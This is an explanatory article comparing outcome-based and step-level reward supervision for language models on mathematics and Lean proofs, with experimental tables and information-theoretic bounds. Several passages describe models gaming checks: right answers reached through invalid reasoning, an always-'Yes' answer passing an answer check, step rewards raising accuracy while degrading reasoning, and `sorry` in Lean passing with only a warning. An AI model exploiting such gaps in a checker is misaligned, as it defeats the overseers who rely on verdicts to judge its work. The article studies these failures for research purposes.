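In 2022, Uesato and colleagues also tested how reward models affected final answers and reasoning on grade-school problems. One solution reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The problem was about a man who uses six face masks a day. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days.

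They sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose one either by majority vote, as with the two models compared earlier, or with a reward model.

| How the model learned | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Mistakes among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Selection by an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
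| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The answer-trained reward model's labels depended only on the final answer, yet using it to choose solutions cut reasoning mistakes among the imitating model's right answers from 11.4% to 4.4%. The reward model's predictions matched human labels on the steps 85% of the time, but the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time.

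Uesato and colleagues suspect that learning to recognise a bad step is easier for a model than working out the right answer internally. The reward model reads the whole solution, even though its training labels depend only on the answer. So the test with o classifies the labels, but a model can still learn something about the steps from labels that don't depend on them.

This depends on bad steps usually leading to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that it may be specific to mathematics, and that in other areas undesirable behaviour could help a system get a high rating. It would also fail on the question about n² + n, because the answer label for the flawed solution is a pass.

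The results also don't show that step labels are unnecessary. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is small compared with the disagreement among annotators, which gave ranges of 0.6% to 8.3% and 0.5% to 6.5% respectively. The step-trained reward model had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the answer-trained model. Lightman and colleagues later argued that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better when there is more of it.

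### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later results vary with what researchers count as success. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared an outcome reward model and a process reward model, each with 72 billion parameters. When each model picked the best of eight solutions, the outcome model's picks had the correct final answer 68.9% of the time on average, and the process model's 69.3%. In another test, the models had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The outcome model scored 38.9 and the process model 78.3, out of 100, on a measure that balances performance on flawed and sound solutions. The two models were trained differently, so the labels alone may not explain this gap, but it almost disappeared when only final answers counted.

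The ranking of two models can even reverse when the task changes from picking right answers to finding errors. Zhang and colleagues trained one process reward model on human step labels and another on labels derived from whether continuations of a step reached the right answer. The second did slightly better at picking right answers (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at finding errors (40.1 against 56.5). They also found that several public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines which solution is chosen, those models worked much like outcome models.

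A model can nevertheless learn to locate errors from a single verdict on each solution. The verifier in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* scored 77.7 on the same error-finding benchmark after training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. It has about 4 billion parameters, and its score is close to that of Qwen's much larger process model. But it is also newer and writes out its checking before giving a verdict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

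*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* reports an experiment that closely parallels changing the output while keeping one verdict, but in training the system that writes the solutions. Mang, Chen and colleagues trained the same base model either on whether its answer was right or on a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. They then measured the share of problems from a 2024 competition for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. It was 26.7% with the answer reward and 62.6% with the whole-solution score. This large gain required no step labels, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the grading criteria and the example scores. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate its contribution from that of the grading format.

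Step rewards can raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on grade-school problems. It got 63.73% of answers right with step rewards and 53.75% with answer rewards. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's reasoning was logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step reward checked whether each calculation matched one in a reference solution, not whether it followed from the earlier steps. With a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward, 60% of the reasoning was well formed and 61.10% of answers were right. These are single training runs, so the differences are only suggestive.

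Step-level rewards have also helped outside mathematics. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), they produced more accurate data-analysis agents than outcome-only rewards did, and the outcome-only run stopped improving after about 200 training steps.

The broadest comparison is less favourable to step labels. Lee and colleagues trained outcome and process reward models under the same conditions and tested them on questions from 14 fields, including law and medicine. The standard outcome and process models performed about equally, and an outcome model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict did best. The standard process model did beat the standard outcome model in a separate mathematics test with human step labels.

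One reason is that another AI model had written the step labels for the 14 fields, and some were wrong. Another is that errors accumulate over longer solutions. If a process model has a 98% chance of approving each valid step, independently of the others, it has about an 82% chance of approving every step of a valid 10-step solution, but only about a 36% chance for 50 steps. Lee and colleagues also found that process models did badly on solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the correct answer.

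They counted rejecting such a solution as an error, because they judged solutions only by the final answer. That seems fair if the model had noticed its mistake and corrected it. But if the mistake remained, as in the flawed solution about n² + n, and the user had asked for a proof, rejecting the solution would have been right.

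## What a pass or a fail leaves unsaid about the steps

Suppose a checker passes a solution exactly when every step in it is valid. If the solution passes, every step is valid, so labelling the steps separately would add no information. If it fails, at least one step is invalid, but the verdict doesn't show which.

Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first error to make the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. They explained that labels on later steps would have given process supervision an even greater advantage.

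### One verdict on ten steps

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A result that is certain has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are fairly easy to predict.

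For a solution with ten steps, let yᵢ be 1 if step i is valid and 0 if it isn't. The verdict is V = y₁ × y₂ × … × y₁₀, which equals 1 only if every step is valid. If each step is valid with probability 0.9, given that all the earlier steps are, the solution passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the entropy of the verdict is about 0.93 bits.

The first error can be at any of the ten steps or nowhere, so its position has eleven possible values. We can find the entropy of this position by uncovering the step labels in order and stopping at the first fail. Each uncovered label gives 0.47 bits, like a toss of the 90% coin, and the average number uncovered is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5, so the entropy is about 3.05 bits. The position determines the verdict, so it adds 3.05 − 0.93, or about 2.12 bits, to what the verdict gives.

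That 2.12 bits is an average over passes, which leave no uncertainty, and fails, which leave about 3.26 bits. This is almost as much as if the first error were equally likely at any of the ten steps (3.32 bits). If labellers carried on past the first error, and the later steps were also valid 90% of the time, the full list of labels would have an entropy of 4.69 bits and would add 3.76 bits to the information in the verdict.

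The balance changes with the error rate and the length of the solution.

| Steps | Chance that each step is valid | Pass rate | Bits in the verdict | Bits in the first-error position | Bits left after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 3.05 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 2.85 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 5.12 | 4.17 |

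When nearly every solution fails, as in the third row, another fail adds little information. Lightman and colleagues gave this as one reason outcome labels are of little use on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error. In the human-labelled data they released, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions ended correctly. They had deliberately collected mostly wrong solutions, so ordinary samples would be correct more often. Still, an outcome label of "incorrect" would give a learner no credit for the good steps before the mistake.

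The last row's pass rate is close to the second's, but locating the error takes more work because there are more places to look. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, however long the solution is.

### When some passes contain mistakes

The calculation so far assumes a checker that passes only fully valid solutions. A check on the final answer also passes solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps, so a pass no longer shows that every step is correct.

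Suppose one in five solutions with an invalid step still reaches the right answer, regardless of where the first error occurs, and every fully valid solution reaches it too. In the ten-step example, the pass rate rises from 0.35 to 0.48, and about 27% of the passes now contain an invalid step. A pass now leaves about 1.73 bits of uncertainty about the first error, up from zero, while a fail still leaves 3.26 bits.

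The verdict is also harder to predict now, with an entropy of almost exactly one bit. But some of that unpredictability comes from whether a mistake happened to affect the answer, which has nothing to do with where the mistake is. Someone who knew the step labels would still be uncertain about the verdict by 0.47 bits on average. The verdict therefore provides only 0.53 bits about the steps (1.00 − 0.47), compared with 0.93 for the stricter checker, and step labels would add 2.53 bits beyond the verdict instead of 2.12.

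The effect is more extreme for the question about n² + n. If a model always ends with "Yes", the answer check passes every solution and gives no information about the steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a work on locating reasoning errors, observes more generally that step labels often expose errors that final answers hide. A single verdict from a checker that reads the steps would also catch the false positives, as in the three-way labelling experiment, but it wouldn't show where the errors are.

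A solution can also fail the answer check even though every step is valid, if it stops before reaching an answer. A search for its first invalid step would find nothing.

### Information depends on the learner

These figures describe the uncertainty of someone who knows how often errors occur but hasn't read the solution. A learner normally has the text. *The Critical Horizon* states that, under outcome supervision, the learner can see every step and lacks only labels for which steps are correct.

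Whether a step follows from the ones before it depends only on the problem and the text. An ideal checker could therefore work out every step label and the overall verdict from the transcript, so neither kind of label would give it any information. The 2.12 bits are extra information only for a learner who can't find the error without help.

One reader of the flawed solution about n² + n tries n = 3, sees that 9 isn't even, and needs no label. Another is sure that something is wrong but can't decide between step 2 and step 3. This reader learns nothing from a fail on the whole solution but gains one bit from a label on step 2. A third reader, who is 99% sure that the solution is sound, would gain log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, from a fail but would still have to find the mistake.

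The solutions Lightman and colleagues sent to human labellers were mostly wrong ones that their current reward model had rated highly. The model had to be wrong about at least one step in each, so the labels were likely to correct it. In a smaller experiment with a large reward model as the labeller, they estimated that choosing mostly such solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. The labelling rules were the same either way, but the selections differed in how much the model being trained had already learned about the solutions.

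### Learning to check steps from outcome labels

If a learner can work out some step labels on its own, training on outcomes might make it better at labeling steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) tests this with a method called Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). The model writes out its check of a solution, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 or 0, based only on whether that prediction is correct.

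For each solution, the model writes a group of responses, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. If six out of eight responses get the verdict right, those six score +0.25 and the other two score −0.75. Training then makes every token in the six more likely, including the step labels, and every token in the other two less likely. No one checks the step labels during training, so a response with bad step labels that reaches the right verdict by luck is reinforced too.

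The researchers prove a lower bound on how much the written checking must have to do with the steps. With V for the true outcome label and Y for the true step labels, it is

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(V | R) − H_b(e) − H(V | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written checking, Z, carries about the step labels beyond what is already in R, the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing. On the right, H(V | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome given R. H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, the model's rate of wrong verdicts. H(V | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain given both R and all the correct step labels, Y.

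The argument is that a model initially unsure of the outcome can judge it reliably only if its written checking supplies the missing information. If the step labels nearly determine the outcome, most of that information must also be about the steps.

In the ten-step example with the strict checker, if R gives no information and the model's verdicts are always right, the bound is 0.93 − 0 − 0 = 0.93 bits. A 10% error rate in the verdicts would reduce it to 0.46 bits. If the outcome is instead the final answer, and one in five flawed solutions reaches the correct answer, perfect verdicts give a bound of 1.00 − 0 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

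The figures 0.93 and 0.53 are exactly the amounts of information, in bits, that the bare verdicts carried about the steps in the earlier calculations. A model could satisfy the bound by writing only "there is a mistake somewhere" whenever that was true, without locating the mistake. The bound can never exceed one bit because the outcome has only two values, while the position of the first error has an entropy of 3.05 bits. The theorem gives a reason to expect some connection between good verdicts and good step-checking, but whether the model learns to find the error has to be tested by experiment.

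The experiments are fairly strong evidence that it can, at least in mathematics. The researchers trained two versions of their 4-billion-parameter model and tested how well each found errors in ProcessBench. They also trained the first version with AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM, two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels without any written checking.

| Model and method | Solutions with outcome labels | ProcessBench score |
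|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, no extra training | 0 | 63.8 |
| Instruct version, AutoPSV | 3,200 | 28.6 |
| Instruct version, AutoPSV | about 197,000 | 45.3 |
| Instruct version, ImplicitPRM | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| Instruct version, ImplicitPRM | about 197,000 | 41.5 |
| Instruct version, TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 |
| Thinking version, no extra training | 0 | 60.3 |
| Thinking version, TIPS | 3,200 | 85.2 |

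With the same number of outcome labels, the same model scored 77.7 or less than 30, depending on the training method. The older methods didn't come close even with about 60 times as many labels, so the amount of information in the labels can't explain the difference. Much of the step-checking ability must have come from the model itself, which already scored 63.8 before this training.

When the Instruct version gave labels without reasoning first, outcome training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote out its checking. Better problem solving doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems left the same model at 62.8, slightly below where it started. In a separate check of 60 solutions, two human annotators found that the trained Instruct model located the first error correctly in 47 and explained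 it correctly in 38 of those.

As the first term of the bound suggests, the method can fail when a model can guess the outcome without examining the steps, because the reward then gives it no reason to examine them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older 7-billion-parameter model, quickly improved its verdicts during training, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. The researchers think it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without properly tracing the error.

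The gains were also smaller on agent tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools. Three models improved at finding the first error by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one of them got worse on one of the four task sets. These gains are only roughly comparable with those on ProcessBench, which is scored differently. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence, or explored unproductively, and then there may be no clearly invalid step to find. In such cases the last term of the bound is large, because even perfect step labels would leave the outcome uncertain.

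### What many verdicts can recover

Several verdicts on related solutions might locate an error that a single fail can't. Suppose a ten-step solution has failed the strict check, and the model then writes five new endings to its first five steps. If those first five steps are valid, each new ending passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so all five would fail only about 1% of the time. If the first five steps contain an error, no ending can pass. Repeating this with shorter or longer beginnings would narrow down the error's location. False positives make this method much less reliable with a final-answer check.

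Jia and colleagues ask more broadly whether a learner given a large fixed collection of transcripts, each with only a total reward, can do about as well as one given a reward for every step. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in each transcript add up as nearly as possible to its known total. They then use this function to fill in the missing step rewards and train on them as though they were real.

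Their main theorem limits how far this can mislead the learner. Let π be any policy, meaning a way of choosing steps. Let J(π) be the average total reward it would really earn, and Ĵ(π) the average according to the filled-in rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ T^(3/2) × √( C log(m/δ) / N )

Here T is the number of steps, N is the number of transcripts, and m is the number of candidate reward functions. Quadrupling the number of transcripts halves the bound on the error, while quadrupling the number of steps makes it eight times as large if nothing else changes.

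C measures how well the data cover what π would do. A state is the situation in which the policy chooses its next step. For each state and step, we divide how often π would reach that state and take that step by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios. If π often takes a step that is rare in the data, C is large and the theorem's guarantee is weak.

Besides adequate coverage, the theorem requires the total reward to be a sum of step rewards. Each step's reward and the next state must depend only on the current state and the step taken. The true reward function must also be among the candidates. Under these conditions, Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow like a power of T.

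A small example shows why totals can be enough. Suppose openings A and B both lead to the same state, which can be followed by ending C or D. In the data, A followed by C has a total reward of 0.75, A followed by D has 0.50, and B followed by C has 0.50. If the rewards for openings and endings add up, switching from C to D lowers the total by 0.25 after either opening, so the learner can predict that B followed by D has a total of 0.25 without having seen that pair. The proof of the theorem uses a similar idea: errors in the estimated rewards for openings or endings would show up in the totals of transcripts that pass through the same state.

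But the learner hasn't found out what each step is worth, because adding 0.1 to the reward for every opening and taking 0.1 from every ending would leave all the totals unchanged. The theorem guarantees accurate averages for whole policies, which is enough for choosing between them, but not that the filled-in numbers would help anyone find an error.

### Does an all-steps-valid verdict fit the sum?

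The strict verdict is a product of step labels, while the theorem is about sums, and a policy can score high on the sum but low on the product. *The Critical Horizon* gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is valid 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are valid, but the chance that all 100 are valid is only about 37%. In a test on 50 solutions to grade-school problems, 16% scored at least 0.8 for step correctness but had a wrong answer. A developer who trains a model to maximise the sum of its step labels may therefore get solutions that usually fail even though most of their steps are valid.

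There are other ways to write the verdict as a sum. The simplest is to give no reward until the last step, then 1 if every step was valid. Another is to start with 1 and subtract 1 at the first invalid step. (The second needs rescaling because the theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1.) Both add up to the right verdict for every solution, but only the second shows where the first error is. Every policy has the same average total reward under both, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the second.

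Both versions also need the state to record whether an earlier step was invalid. The full text so far, which is the usual state for a language model, contains that information. But with that state, two solutions share a state only if they are identical up to that point. The openings and endings in the small example could no longer be recombined, because "A followed by C" and "B followed by C" would never pass through the same state.

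This makes coverage worse. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the new policy is twice as likely to make a certain choice as the policy that produced the data. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, C can be as low as 2. If the state is the full text, the ratio for the complete solution is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that with the full text as the state, their measure of coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole transcripts, which can be exponentially worse.

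Even with good coverage, factors that grow like a power of T can make a practical difference. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that training a verifier for n-step solutions takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or about 4.3 times as many for ten steps. Guo reports a measured ratio of about 4.8 on a mathematics dataset whose solutions average 14.3 steps. The theoretical claim is doubtful because the two error bounds given as its basis differ only by a logarithmic factor. The measured ratio is more useful, though it comes from one dataset.

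### When the cost of outcome labels grows exponentially

*The Critical Horizon* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than Jia and colleagues. It examines how many pass-or-fail outcomes someone would need to tell which of two hypotheses is true when they differ only in what happens at step t. For example, one hypothesis might be that the step is valid and the other that it contains an error.

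The analysis groups together texts with the same meaning, so that two ways of writing "x = 5" count as one abstract state. Just after step t, the two hypotheses give different probabilities for these states, and Δ² measures how different. Each later step blurs the difference because different states can lead to the same next state. At most a fraction η of the difference survives each step. If k steps remain before the outcome, the number of outcomes needed is at least

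(1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

where ε is the largest acceptable value for the two error probabilities added together. With η = 0.7, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 290 outcomes when ten steps remain and about 360,000 when thirty remain. The result requires η to be less than 1, and the last abstract state has to determine the outcome. If every state led to its own distinct successor, η would be 1 and nothing would fade.

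The all-steps-valid verdict behaves this way because an invalid step changes it only if every other step is valid. Suppose a model gets every step after the first right 90% of the time, and someone wants to know whether it gets the first step right 90% or 80% of the time. For ten-step solutions, the pass rate would be 34.9% or 31.0%, and telling them apart would take at least about 115 verdicts. For fifty-step solutions, it would be 0.52% or 0.46%, and telling them apart would take at least about 11,000.

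In this example, the uncertain step's position doesn't matter, because a product is the same in any order. *The Critical Horizon* describes early steps as the hardest to judge, but that comparison keeps Δ² fixed. Under the all-steps-valid rule, Δ² is smaller for later steps, because earlier errors have already invalidated many solutions. Distance from the end matters if the learner starts from opening steps known to be valid, because then only later errors can hide an error at the step being judged.

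A few step labels can shorten the distance. If all steps blur the signal at the same rate, spacing the labels evenly is best for the worst-placed step. Four labels would divide a fifty-step solution into stretches of ten and, at the values used above, reduce the minimum number of outcomes from tens of millions or more to a few hundred. It is less certain how much they would help with a real model. The main numerical tests of the fading signal used artificial chains in which the researcher had set η in advance, so they can't show how quickly the signal fades in a language model's reasoning.

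The two theories don't contradict each other. *The Critical Horizon* gives a single reward at the end, which can also be written as a sum, so the difference between a sum and a product doesn't separate the theories. One important difference is coverage. Suppose the policy that produced the data gets each step right 90% of the time, and the learner wants to evaluate a policy that never makes a mistake. The second policy always reaches a sound solution, while the first does so with probability 0.9^T, where T is the number of steps. C is therefore at least 1/0.9^T, which is about 2.9 for ten steps, 194 for fifty and 38,000 for a hundred. The bound from Jia and colleagues still holds, but it now contains a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Critical Horizon* gives this as the reason its setting falls outside theirs.

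However, poor coverage alone doesn't prove that step labels are better. Jia and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy from step rewards is also proportional to C. If the data rarely contain a sound fifty-step solution, step labels on unsound ones may not be enough to learn how to complete a sound one.

The theories also differ in what evidence the learner can use. The exponential bound counts only passes and fails. The method of Jia and colleagues also uses the text, so it can connect the same kind of step across many transcripts. A learner that keeps seeing "n² is even and n is even" in solutions that fail a strict check could learn to associate that line with failure, even without a step label. This is closer to how TIPS works, and to how any reward model works when it reads the whole solution. Finally, the theories have different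 goals. Jia and colleagues want to estimate how well a policy does on average, while *The Critical Horizon* is about determining whether a particular step went wrong.

An exponential gap can also arise when solutions are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work to learners that gather new data as they go. They found that outcome rewards are again almost as good as step rewards when a related measure of coverage is small. But they also constructed a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The data needed grow roughly like d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d with only the total. The difficulty in that family comes from the form of the reward function.

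## Proofs checked by machine

A proof assistant comes close to the strict checker in the entropy calculations, which passes a solution exactly when every step is valid. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, also records what each command in the proof did, so a single run can give a developer a verdict on the whole proof and some information about every step.

### From statement to verdict

A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it, usually with a series of *tactics*, commands that reduce what remains to be proved. rzeta0 (2024), in *trouble starting a simple proof (n^2+n is even)*, asked Lean's online community for help with the claim about n² + n, and Damiano Testa replied with a short proof. This is a lightly adapted version:

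```
theorem sum_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n^2 + n = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, rfl | rfl⟩ := Nat.even_or_odd' n
  · use m * (2 * m + 1)
    ring
  · use (m + 1) * (2 * m + 1)
    ring
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number n, there is a natural number k such that n² + n = 2k. (ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0.) Everything after `by` is the proof. The `obtain` line splits the problem into two cases, using a library fact that every n equals either 2m or 2m + 1 for some m. In each case, `use` supplies a value for k, and `ring` proves an equation by the ordinary rules of algebra.

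While the tactics run, Lean keeps a list of *goals*, the things still to be proved.

| After this tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | Some k satisfies n² + n = 2k |
| `obtain` | Even case: some k satisfies (2m)² + 2m = 2k. Odd case: some k satisfies (2m + 1)² + (2m + 1) = 2k |
| first `use` | (2m)² + 2m = 2m(2m + 1), and the odd case |
| first `ring` | The odd case |
| second `use` | (2m + 1)² + (2m + 1) = 2(m + 1)(2m + 1) |
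| second `ring` | None |

*ProofBridge* (2025), a paper on translating proofs into Lean, describes how a program can follow this process. Lean applies the tactics one at a time, and after each it either updates the goals or returns an error that identifies the faulty tactic.

The tactics build a second version of the proof, called a *proof term*, which is one long expression in a much simpler language, with every inference spelled out. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls this translation *elaboration*. During elaboration, Lean also fills a side table, the info trees, which links each piece of the author's text to the goals at that point. Tools that report on individual tactics read this table.

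The finished term goes to the *kernel*, a small program that checks it against the rules of Lean's logic. If a tactic has a bug and builds a bad term, the kernel should reject it, so according to *Tactic Proofs* in The Lean Language Reference, such a bug at worst causes a confusing error message rather than an incorrect proof. Independent versions of the kernel, written in Rust and in Lean itself, can check the same term again.

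The two kinds of label therefore come from different parts of Lean. The kernel's check supports the verdict on the whole proof, and its guarantee applies to the finished term. Labels on single tactics come from elaboration, and a failed proof has no finished term to back them up. (Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so a developer who uses Lean's verdict as a reward has to reject proofs that contain it.)

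### A valid step can be the wrong step

Suppose the writer copies the value of k from the even case into the odd case, so that the second `use` line becomes `use m * (2 * m + 1)`. Lean accepts the line. The goal is now (2m + 1)² + (2m + 1) = 2m(2m + 1), which is false for every m, because the left side comes to 4m² + 6m + 2 and the right side to 4m² + 2m. When `ring` can't prove an equation, it tidies both sides and leaves the result as a goal. Lean then reports an error in roughly this form:

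```
unsolved goals
m : ℕ
⊢ 2 + m * 6 + m ^ 2 * 4 = m * 2 + m ^ 2 * 4
```

The symbol ⊢ marks what is still to be proved. The problem appears only after `ring` runs, but the mistake is in the line before it.

Lean accepted that line because it was *locally sound*, meaning that proving the goals the tactic left would be enough to prove the goal it started from. If the false equation were true, there would be a suitable k. But the line replaced a provable goal with one that cannot be proved.

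Leaving out a case has a similar effect. The flawed argument about n² + n treated every number as even, and one way to write it in Lean is to delete the last two lines of the proof. All the remaining tactics succeed, and Lean reports the odd case as an unsolved goal. In the prose version, a step label would fail the sentence "n² is even and n is even". In this Lean version, no tactic is invalid, and the proof fails because it is incomplete. (A writer who stated in Lean that every n is even would get an error at that point, since no tactic could prove it.)

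A failed tactic doesn't show that the goal is false. In *why ring doesn't work on ring*, Zhai (2024) tried to prove a(b + c) = ab + ac with the `ring` tactic and got an "unsolved goals" message. The equation is true in any ring, a kind of number system in which ab need not equal ba, and Zhai had already proved it with another tactic. The `ring` tactic failed because it works only where the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

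Lean's error messages can be specific. In an example from *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model had to prove that the product of an irrational number and a non-zero rational number y is irrational. The model supplied a proof that y is non-zero as a real number, but the library fact required a proof that y is non-zero as a rational number. Lean gave the line of the error, the type of the argument it received and the type it expected, and the model corrected the proof on its next attempt.

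### Training on labels for tactics

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used this information to train two models, each with 7 billion parameters. The models wrote whole proofs in Lean, without first reasoning in English. Kim and Yun gave each tactic T in a proof Y a score φ:

- φ(Y, T) = 1 if the proof passes
- φ(Y, T) = d₁ = −0.05 if the proof fails and T comes before the first error
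- φ(Y, T) = d₂ = −0.10 if the proof fails and T is at or after the first error

Every tactic in a passing proof gets the top score, so anyone who knows that the proof passed already knows the scores. The scores differ only in failing proofs, and the verdict on a failing proof doesn't show where the error is.

The third line contains a *first-error rule*, under which every tactic after the first failed one also counts as failed. Uesato and colleagues used the same convention for grade-school arithmetic. Kim and Yun justify the rule on the grounds that a language model writes its proof from left to right, so everything after the first error builds on an invalid beginning.

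In Lean, a proof is more like a tree, and the two branches of the proof about n² + n don't depend on each other. If the writer ends the even case with `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that can't handle the squares, the `obtain` line and the first `use` get −0.05, and `omega` gets −0.10. The two tactics for the odd case also get −0.10, although they are correct. If the writer had put the odd case first, those two tactics would have come before the error and got −0.05.

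To turn the scores into training signals, Kim and Yun had the model write four proofs of each statement. Let g be 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for one that fails, and let "mean" and "sd" be the average and standard deviation of g over the four. The signal for a token is

A = (g − mean)/sd + b × (φ − mean)

where b is 1 for the first token of each tactic and 0 for all other tokens. As in TIPS, a positive signal makes the token more likely in future and a negative one less likely. The first part is ordinary outcome-based training and is the same for every token in a proof. The second part applies only where the model chooses a tactic, since the first token usually belongs to its name.

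If one of the four proofs passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The signals on the first tokens are then:

| Tactic | Outcome part | Tactic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the passing proof | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| In a failing proof, before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failing proof, at or after the error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Training discourages the valid tactics in a failing proof almost as strongly as the invalid ones. The labels matter more when all four proofs fail. The outcome part is then zero, because the proofs all have the same outcome, and the signals are −0.05 before the error and −0.10 from the error on. When all four pass, both parts are zero.

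Kim and Yun tested the models on formal problems from MiniF2F, which is based largely on mathematics competitions, and ProofNet, which is taken from undergraduate textbooks. The figures below are the percentages of problems for which at least one of 32 or 64 attempts passed.

| Model and training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before this training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
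| STP-Lean, outcome only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean, outcome and tactics | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean, outcome and tactics, with d₁ = d₂ | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before this training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, outcome only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, outcome and tactics | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

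Adding tactic scores gave a small but fairly consistent improvement over outcome-only training, beating it in seven of the eight comparisons and tying in the other. The gains range from 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, and many of the results have standard deviations of half a point or more. ProofNet's test set has 186 problems, so the gain from 17.4% to 18.6% is about two problems.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from locating errors. In the version with d₁ = d₂ = −0.10, every tactic in a passing proof scores 1 and every tactic in a failing proof scores −0.10. These scores depend only on the verdict, so they meet the test for outcome labels, even though they are copied onto each tactic. This version still did better than outcome-only training on MiniF2F, and at 32 attempts it did best of all. Part of the improvement there may come from putting extra weight on the moments when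 the model chooses a tactic. On ProofNet, this version did worse than the one that distinguished tactics before the error from those after it. Kim and Yun conclude that the distinction is essential for consistent results. The ProofNet figures support this conclusion, though the differences are again only one or two problems.

Other variations give some support to the design. Dropping the first-error rule lowered all four of STP-Lean's results, by between 0.7 and 1.2 points. Training on tactic scores without the outcome part gave 56.8% on MiniF2F at 64 attempts, almost the same as before training. (Even those scores include the verdict, since a tactic can get a 1 only in a passing proof.)

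Whether a proof passed also depended on the time limit. Kim and Yun allowed Lean 15 seconds per proof, counted anything slower as a failure, and scored its tactics zero. A 5-second limit gave the worst results because it cut off too many good proofs. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, perhaps because they favoured short proofs.

In one failed proof that Kim and Yun describe, the labels did not identify the real problem. The task, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find every function f on the integers for which f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega` to finish. That call was the first error, because the goal involved an unknown function and all integers, which `omega` cannot handle. The substitutions got the milder penalty because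 they were all valid, but they had not brought the proof any closer to completion.

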